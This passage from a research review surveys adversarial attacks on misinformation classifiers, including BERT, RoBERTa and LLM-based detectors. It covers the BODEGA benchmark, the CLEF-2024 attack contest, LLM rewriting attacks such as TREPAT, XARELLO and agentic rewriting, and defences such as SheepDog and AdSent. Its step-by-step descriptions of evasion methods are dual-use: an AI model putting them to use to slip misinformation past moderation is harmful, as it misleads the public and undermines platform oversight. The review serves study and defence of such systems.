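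Jin and colleagues' film reviews allow a fairer comparison because the task is the same and the texts differ mostly in length. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on reviews of about 20 words and to 13.6% on reviews of about 215 words, so length made little difference to how easily BERT was fooled. The attack had to change roughly three words in a short review and 13 in a long one, but the edits to long reviews were less conspicuous because they affected 6.1% of the text instead of 16.7%. Finding those edits took seven times as many queries as for short reviews.

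Another reason the BODEGA score favours long texts is that it measures similarity over the whole text, including parts the classifier doesn't read. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) gives the length of the partisan news articles as 1,972 words. BODEGA's BiLSTM reads at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and BERT has a similar limit. Most of a typical article therefore has no effect on the label, and an attacker can leave it unchanged to get a higher score.

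### The 2024 contest

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes InCrediblAE, a contest in which six teams tried to outperform the older attacks. The contest used BODEGA's four datasets and a fifth, in which a classifier decides whether a tweet supports a known false claim about COVID-19. The fifth dataset has only 1,130 training texts and 595 texts to attack.

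The teams could practise on the BiLSTM and BERT. The organisers withheld the third classifier, a RoBERTa model trained to resist attacks, until a week before the deadline. They first trained it on the ordinary data, then ran BERT-ATTACK on the training texts and trained it again with the successful edits included. With five datasets and three classifiers, each team had 15 attacks to run, and the organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score.

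A team called OpenFact won with 0.75, followed by TextTrojaners with 0.71. The other four teams scored between 0.35 and 0.49. BERT-ATTACK would have scored 0.43 and DeepWordBug 0.27.

The extra training gave RoBERTa some protection against BERT-ATTACK, the attack it was trained on, but not on every task. BERT-ATTACK changed 32% of RoBERTa's labels on propaganda, compared with 70% of BERT's. On partisan news, it changed 67% of RoBERTa's labels and 96% of BERT's. On fact-checking, it changed slightly more of RoBERTa's labels (79%) than BERT's (77%). The contest included no RoBERTa model without the extra training, so some of the improvement may come from RoBERTa itself.

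The new attacks still worked against RoBERTa. OpenFact changed 93% of its labels on propaganda and at least 99% on partisan news, fact-checking and COVID-19, but only 71% on rumours. TextTrojaners changed 87% on rumours but needed an average of 15,458 queries per thread.

### How OpenFact won

The OpenFact team combined existing attacks and used a second one whenever the first failed. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built the method in stages.

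The attack adapted BERT-ATTACK, which blanks out each word to see how much it matters. The adapted version instead tried up to 36 substitutes for every word and ranked the words by the largest effect any substitute had. Ranking the words in a 25-word sentence could take up to 900 queries, compared with about 25 for blanking out each word. The attack then replaced the most important word. If the label didn't change, it replaced the two most important words, and so on up to seven. If that also failed, it ran the genetic attack.

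A simpler pair of attacks worked better. The first swapped words for near neighbours in the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses, and TextFooler itself took over when this failed. Better still was CLARE, which has a language model fill in blanks in the text. CLARE can replace a word, insert a new one or merge two neighbouring words into one. For fact-checking with BERT as the victim, the scores rose as follows:

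| Method | BODEGA score | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.54 | 78% |
| Modified BERT-ATTACK, then genetic | 0.66 | 97% |
| Word-vector swaps, then TextFooler | 0.74 | 94% |
| CLARE | 0.80 | 100% |

The team had no time to run CLARE on the long articles and rumour threads, so it used word-vector swaps and TextFooler on those. It concluded that longer texts make a high BODEGA score harder to achieve. But its best results, 0.91 against BERT and 0.89 against the BiLSTM, were on partisan news, which has the longest texts.

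OpenFact had trouble recording its queries and was the only team that didn't report how many it made. It is therefore unclear whether its winning method would work against a service that limits queries.

### When people checked the meaning

The organisers then asked people to check whether the edits preserved the meaning. They took 100 successful edits from each team, all from the fact-checking attack on RoBERTa. A participant and an organiser judged each pair of texts, and a third person settled disagreements.

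The results almost reversed the ranking. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it, to estimate how often each attack changed the label without changing the meaning:

| Team | Average BODEGA score, whole contest | Labels changed | Meaning preserved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
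| Palöri | 0.48 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

With 100 edits per team, the difference between MMU_NLP and TurQUaz is too small to matter, but the gap between them and the contest's leaders is very large.

SINAI replaced letters with look-alikes, and MMU_NLP did so for some of its edits. TurQUaz also split words by inserting spaces, which sometimes made the text unreadable. The three teams whose edits rarely preserved the meaning all replaced whole words.

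Lewoniewski and colleagues read a sample of their own edits and found that about half added false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed the meaning. One edit changed "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack". The film did have one, so if the classifier changed its answer from "refuted" to "supported", it was right both times. OpenFact's 100% success rate on fact-checking therefore probably includes some cases where the classifier judged the edited claim correctly.

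They point out that their texts average six sentences, so most of the meaning survives when one changes. This argument is reasonable for news articles, but in fact-checking the label depends on a single claim.

TextTrojaners did worst, with 7% of its edits preserving the meaning, 63% changing it and 30% making no sense. Fazla and colleagues, who include members of that team, attribute the changed meanings to the language model, which suggests words that fit the sentence whether or not they resemble the original. They suspect that the nonsense came largely from an option to delete words.

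BLEURT scores reflected little of this. In the fact-checking attack on RoBERTa, TextTrojaners' edits averaged 0.84 for semantic similarity, higher than MMU_NLP's 0.78. One likely reason is that BODEGA scores the claim and the evidence separately and averages the two. If the evidence is unchanged and scores 1, a ruined claim that scores 0.68 still gives an average of 0.84.

The human check was also limited to fact-checking, where changing a single name or date can make a claim false, so the winning attacks may have preserved the meaning better on news articles. The first two judges agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The description of the published data, *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, lists 680 judgements instead of 600, without explaining the difference.

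The judges also weren't asked whether a text looked suspicious. The organisers acknowledge that readers may distrust a message with oddly shaped letters, even if they understand it. A platform could probably stop much of SINAI's attack without retraining its classifier by converting common look-alike characters back to ordinary letters before classifying a text.

### Unlimited attempts and visible scores

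Like BODEGA, the contest put no limit on queries. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), which adds a query limit to BODEGA, cites an estimate that social media platforms allow a user between 10 and 100 posts a day. At that rate, BERT-ATTACK's 76 queries for a propaganda sentence would take one account between a day and just over a week. The 15,458 queries that TextTrojaners needed for a rumour thread would take at least five months.

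The attacker could split the work across several accounts or prepare edits on a surrogate classifier. But the BODEGA experiments don't test how often edits prepared on one classifier also fool another, so they don't show how much a surrogate would help.

Hiding the classifier's score would probably hinder attackers more than limiting their queries. Seven of BODEGA's eight attacks use the score to decide which edit to try next. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, although they think regulation such as the EU's Digital Services Act might change that. The exception is SCPN, whose best average was 0.11. But it usually failed because its paraphrases lost the original meaning, so a better paraphraser might succeed with the labels alone.

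## 2023 to 2026: Language models that rewrite misinformation to pass classifiers

The winning attacks in the 2024 contest replaced single words, had no limit on queries to the classifier, and usually changed the meaning of the claims they edited. A language model can rephrase several words at once, which should make it easier to keep the meaning and fool the classifier in fewer attempts.

### TREPAT: splitting a rewrite into small changes

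In October 2024, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion presented a method called TREPAT in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. TREPAT first splits the text into sentences or long phrases, because small language models tend to leave things out when they rewrite longer passages. A language model then produces five versions of each piece.

These versions usually change more than necessary. In one example, the model turns "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." TREPAT compares the two sentences and finds three separate changes: "surge in" for "rise of", "has caused" for "is resulting in", and "unease" for "discontent". Any one of them might be enough to change the classifier's label.

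Three changes allow seven combinations, but ten allow 1,023, which is too many to test, so TREPAT uses beam search. It tries each change separately, keeps the five versions that lower the victim classifier's score most, and adds further changes only to those. Suppose a text scores 0.94, and changing one phrase to "surge in" lowers the score to 0.80, while changing another to "unease" lowers it to 0.70. Both versions stay in the search, and combining the two changes might lower the score to 0.48, enough to pass. If the changes run out, the language model rewrites the best version so far.

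The choice of language model made little difference. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the six tested, did best on partisan news and rumours, so an attacker doesn't need an expensive model. Asking for a more informal register helped with news, propaganda and fact-checking, while asking for a more formal one helped with tweets.

### Results with 50 queries

Przybyła and colleagues tested TREPAT on the four BODEGA tasks with a limit of 50 queries per text. They also tested a simpler version that submits the rewrites whole. The table shows the share of labels changed, in either direction:

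| Task | Words per text | BERT: BERT-ATTACK | BERT: whole rewrites | BERT: small changes | Gemma 7B: BERT-ATTACK | Gemma 7B: whole rewrites | Gemma 7B: small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 709 | 0% | 30% | 19% | 0% | 23% | 13% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5% | 17% | 14% | 7% | 22% | 18% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 31% | 64% | 44% | 33% | 55% | 34% |
| Propaganda | 24 | 35% | 56% | 39% | 36% | 75% | 39% |

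BERT-ATTACK fails on news because it uses one query per word to rank the words by importance, and reaches its query limit before replacing any. A modified version that picks words at random changed 11% of BERT's labels on news and 20% of Gemma 7B's. Much of TREPAT's lead on long texts therefore comes from skipping the ranking step. TREPAT's rewritten articles stayed closer to the originals, though, with a semantic similarity of at least 0.90, compared with about 0.67 for the modified BERT-ATTACK.

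On propaganda, the whole rewrites changed 75% of Gemma 7B's labels, but their average similarity to the original was only 0.41. This lowered their BODEGA score to 0.16, compared with 0.25 for BERT-ATTACK. Across the 16 combinations of task and victim classifier, one of the two TREPAT versions had the best BODEGA score in 14 and tied for first in another.

The query limit still made the attacks much less effective. TREPAT's best scores against BERT were 0.26 on partisan news and 0.38 on fact-checking, compared with 0.60 and 0.53 for the best unlimited attacks in the original benchmark. TREPAT beat the older attacks at limits between 10 and 100 queries, but BeamAttack, which replaces words, scored higher at 250.

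TREPAT also needs the classifier's numerical score. Przybyła and colleagues kept this requirement so that a platform could use the program to test its own classifier but an outsider couldn't simply run it against the platform.

### Whether TREPAT kept the meaning

Two linguists compared 350 of TREPAT's edits with those of the best older attack for each task and victim classifier. When they had a preference, they thought TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64% of propaganda cases, 66% of fact-checking cases, 69% of rumours and 75% of news articles. On fact-checking, they found the older attacks' wording more natural in 60% of cases. They agreed with each other 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

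These judgements are relative, and the 2024 contest had shown that the competing methods were weak, so an edit can preserve the meaning better than a bad word swap does and still distort it.

In the claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters*, where BERT-ATTACK had changed the year, TREPAT called the film "an american 1986 american movie", which is clumsy but still true. Another claim was that Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers, and the evidence was that the team had selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT's rewrite of the evidence mentions the draft twice but omits the team, so a changed verdict from the classifier may have been correct.

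### XARELLO: learning from earlier attempts

TREPAT starts from scratch with every text, whereas someone who posts misinformation for a living would learn which changes get past a classifier. In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) simulated such an attacker with a program called XARELLO.

XARELLO uses reinforcement learning. In a practice phase, it replaces words in sample texts and receives a reward after each change. If a change lowers the victim classifier's score for the original label from 0.94 to 0.80, the reward is 0.14. If it flips the label, the reward is 1. A neural network learns to predict the reward for every replacement, with 20 candidates for each position in the text. In the attack phase, XARELLO no longer learns and makes the change with the highest predicted reward.

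The table shows the share of labels changed, with the average number of queries in brackets:

| Task | BERT: BERT-ATTACK | BERT: XARELLO | Gemma 2B: BERT-ATTACK | Gemma 2B: XARELLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 97% (648) | 58% (564) | 91% (943) | 76% (374) |
| Rumours | 44% (774) | 44% (632) | 73% (703) | 49% (539) |
| Fact-checking | 77% (147) | 100% (7) | 83% (192) | 100% (7) |
| Propaganda | 70% (80) | 96% (30) | 72% (78) | 99% (15) |

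On fact-checking, XARELLO needed only seven queries to flip nearly every label. Without the practice phase, it needed 74 queries against BERT and changed 86% of the labels. XARELLO did much worse on news, probably because an article that fills BERT's 512-token window offers 10,240 possible replacements, too many to explore.

The bracketed figures leave out the practice phase. For fact-checking, XARELLO goes through 3,200 texts 20 times, with five attempts at each text and up to five changes per attempt, which takes between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. Against BERT, it then needs about 140 fewer queries per claim than BERT-ATTACK, so it must attack at least 2,300 claims to make up for the practice queries. Lowd and Meek's spammer faced the same trade-off, but 60,000 test messages were enough to build a reusable list of good words. A platform that retrained its classifier often might also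 make what XARELLO learned useless, though Przybyła and colleagues didn't test this.

The XARELLO paper includes a manual review of 67 of the propaganda edits that had fooled BERT, many of which a reader would notice. XARELLO often replaced parts of words, producing non-words such as "vassations" for "vocations". It also replaced emotive words with bland ones such as "new" or "big", and about half of these replacements were ungrammatical. The paper calls Gemma the most vulnerable classifier, but by average BODEGA score the small BiLSTM network was easier to attack, at 0.68 compared with 0.58 for Gemma and 0.46 for BERT, the hardest.

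### Fake news in the style of CNN

The simplest way to use a language model is to have it rewrite articles without querying the detectors during the rewriting. Wu, Guo and Hooi did this in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (October 2023), asking GPT-3.5 to rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid.

They also built a detector, SheepDog, to resist this attack. SheepDog is a RoBERTa classifier that sees each training article in three versions: the original, a neutral or objective rewrite, and a sensational or emotional one. Its training minimises the sum of three losses:

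total loss = news loss + style loss + explanation loss

The news loss is high if SheepDog mislabels the original article. The style loss is high if its predictions for the two rewrites differ from its prediction for the original. The explanation loss is high if SheepDog fails to predict the flaws GPT-3.5 attributed to a fake article, such as a lack of credible sources.

The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the two labels, before and after restyling. A detector that labels everything fake scores 0.33. PolitiFact and LUN are mostly political, and GossipCop covers celebrities.

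| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.70 → 0.42 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.33 |
| SheepDog | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.86 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had no special training for the task, were less accurate than RoBERTa to begin with, and on PolitiFact and GossipCop their scores also fell further than RoBERTa's. Llama 2 scored 0.26 on GossipCop, worse than if it had given every article the same label, so style must have misled it.

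Varied training helped most on LUN, where SheepDog scored 33 points more than RoBERTa under attack, compared with 5 more on PolitiFact and 3 more on GossipCop. Nearly all of the improvement came from the rewrites. Without them, SheepDog scored 0.53 on the restyled LUN articles, about the same as RoBERTa, while without the explanations it still scored 0.85. The gain was probably largest on LUN because its fake articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, whose distinctive styles an ordinary detector learns to rely on.

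Wu and colleagues restyled the real articles as well as the fake ones, so the F1 scores don't show how many fake articles got past the detectors. Part of the drop in F1 comes from real articles that were rewritten in a tabloid style and that the detectors then labeled fake.

GPT-3.5 also wrote both the training rewrites and the attack articles, though with different instructions. When GPT-3.5 checked whether rewriting had preserved the content, it rated the main claims as matching in 86% to 89% of cases. In a printed example, it weakened an accusation by inserting "allegedly".

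### Newer language models as detectors

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, from January 2026, tested two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on articles that a language model had rewritten in a positive, negative or neutral tone. When real articles were made negative and fake ones positive, the two prompted models lost 4 to 5 F1 points, compared with 16 to 22 for RoBERTa. Their drop was smaller because they started with lower scores. Before the rewriting, Llama's F1 was 0.73 on PolitiFact and 0.54 on GossipCop, and Qwen's was lower on both.

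For Llama, the paper also reports how individual verdicts changed, which gives the figure that matters most to someone spreading fake news. Of the fake articles that Llama had caught, these numbers passed as real after rewriting:

| New tone | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4 of 22 | 26 of 267 |
| Negative | 2 of 22 | 34 of 267 |
| Neutral | 10 of 22 | 128 of 267 |

A single neutral rewrite, made without feedback from the Llama detector, got nearly half of the caught articles past it. But Llama had caught only 22 of 45 fake articles on PolitiFact and 267 of 792 on GossipCop, so about two-thirds of the GossipCop fakes evaded it without a rewrite. Rewriting also carried a small risk, since Llama caught the neutral versions of 62 GossipCop fakes that it had originally missed.

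One expert compared 30 rewritten articles with their originals. The model preserved the facts in all ten neutral articles but in only seven of the ten negative ones, mostly because it altered quotations. In this small sample, the most successful rewrites were also the most faithful.

When the same study retested SheepDog, swapping the tone of real and fake articles lowered its F1 by 11.5 points on PolitiFact and 6.4 on GossipCop, so training on varied styles gave only partial protection. When articles were rewritten in a neutral tone, SheepDog caught 98% of the fakes on PolitiFact, up from 88% of the originals, but accepted only 69% of the real articles there and 7% on GossipCop. A neutral rewrite would therefore not help fake news get past SheepDog, but honest writers who used a language model to tone down their articles could have them blocked.

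The best evidence for improved robustness comes from the study's own detector, AdSent, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on neutral rewrites. It has a language model neutralise every incoming article before judging it. AdSent caught 84% of PolitiFact fakes both before and after the attacker's neutral rewriting. On the test Wu and colleagues designed for SheepDog, which uses articles in the style of named publications, AdSent's F1 was 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 for SheepDog.

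The PolitiFact test has only 45 fake articles, so each one is worth about two percentage points. The neutral attack is also nearly the same operation that AdSent performs on every article. Neither SheepDog nor AdSent has been tested against a program like TREPAT, which keeps changing the wording until the classifier gets it wrong. TREPAT and XARELLO beat classifiers built on Gemma, but those classifiers had no style-varied training.

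Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are small models from 2024. As of October 2026, no known rewriting attack has targeted the leading models of 2026 as fake-news detectors. Lai's test of GPT-5.2 on restyled celebrity stories comes closest, but those stories were real, so the test measured false alarms.

### Ten attempts and a yes-or-no answer

Tests of rewriting attacks on automated fact-checkers have come closer to the conditions an outside attacker would face. In *CAMOUFLAGE* (May 2025), Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues reported an average success rate of 46.92% against four systems that check claims against evidence, two of them real-world services.

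In a follow-up, *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (April 2026) allow the attacker only ten queries per claim, and the attacker learns only whether the system labels the claim true or false. One language model rewrites the claim. If the attempt fails, a second model reads the result and revises the first model's instructions. Automatic checks require the rewritten claim to be fluent, stay similar to the original and keep its main assertion.

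The attack succeeded in 19.95% to 40.34% of cases against fact-checkers based on language models, and in 97.02% against an older system with a fixed keyword search. Without the second model, it still succeeded in 14.55% to 35.92% of cases against the newer systems, so rewriting alone accounts for most of its success. Older word-changing attacks succeeded in at most 3.90% of cases against the newer systems, but they need numerical scores and so had to be developed on surrogate classifiers. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison uneven.

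The 2025 and 2026 papers may describe largely the same tests. Given the published range, the later paper's four systems must average between 44% and 49%, which is consistent with the earlier paper's 46.92%. The two results therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The later paper's formula counts a rewrite as a success whenever a system gives the wrong verdict on it, whether the system passes a false claim or rejects a true one. Unless the test set excludes claims that the system had already misjudged, some of these successes are errors that the rewrite did not cause.

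A defence aimed at complicated sentences and hedging, both common in the successful rewrites, reduced the attack's success rate by up to 65.18%. The hedging also casts some doubt on the attack, as it did with DECEIVE-AFC, because the automatic checks could easily miss that a rewrite has weakened the claim.

Cen addresses the problem in *AtomEval* by breaking claims into their basic statements and counting a changed verdict as a success only if the rewrite still makes the original false claim. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) suggests how much difference such checks can make. It used a language model to rewrite claims with 23 rhetorical techniques, such as exaggeration or changing the subject, and tested whether the correct label stayed the same. Eight techniques failed because they preserved the label in 80% of cases or fewer. With the other 15, fewer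 than 1.5% of the rewritten claims switched between true and false.
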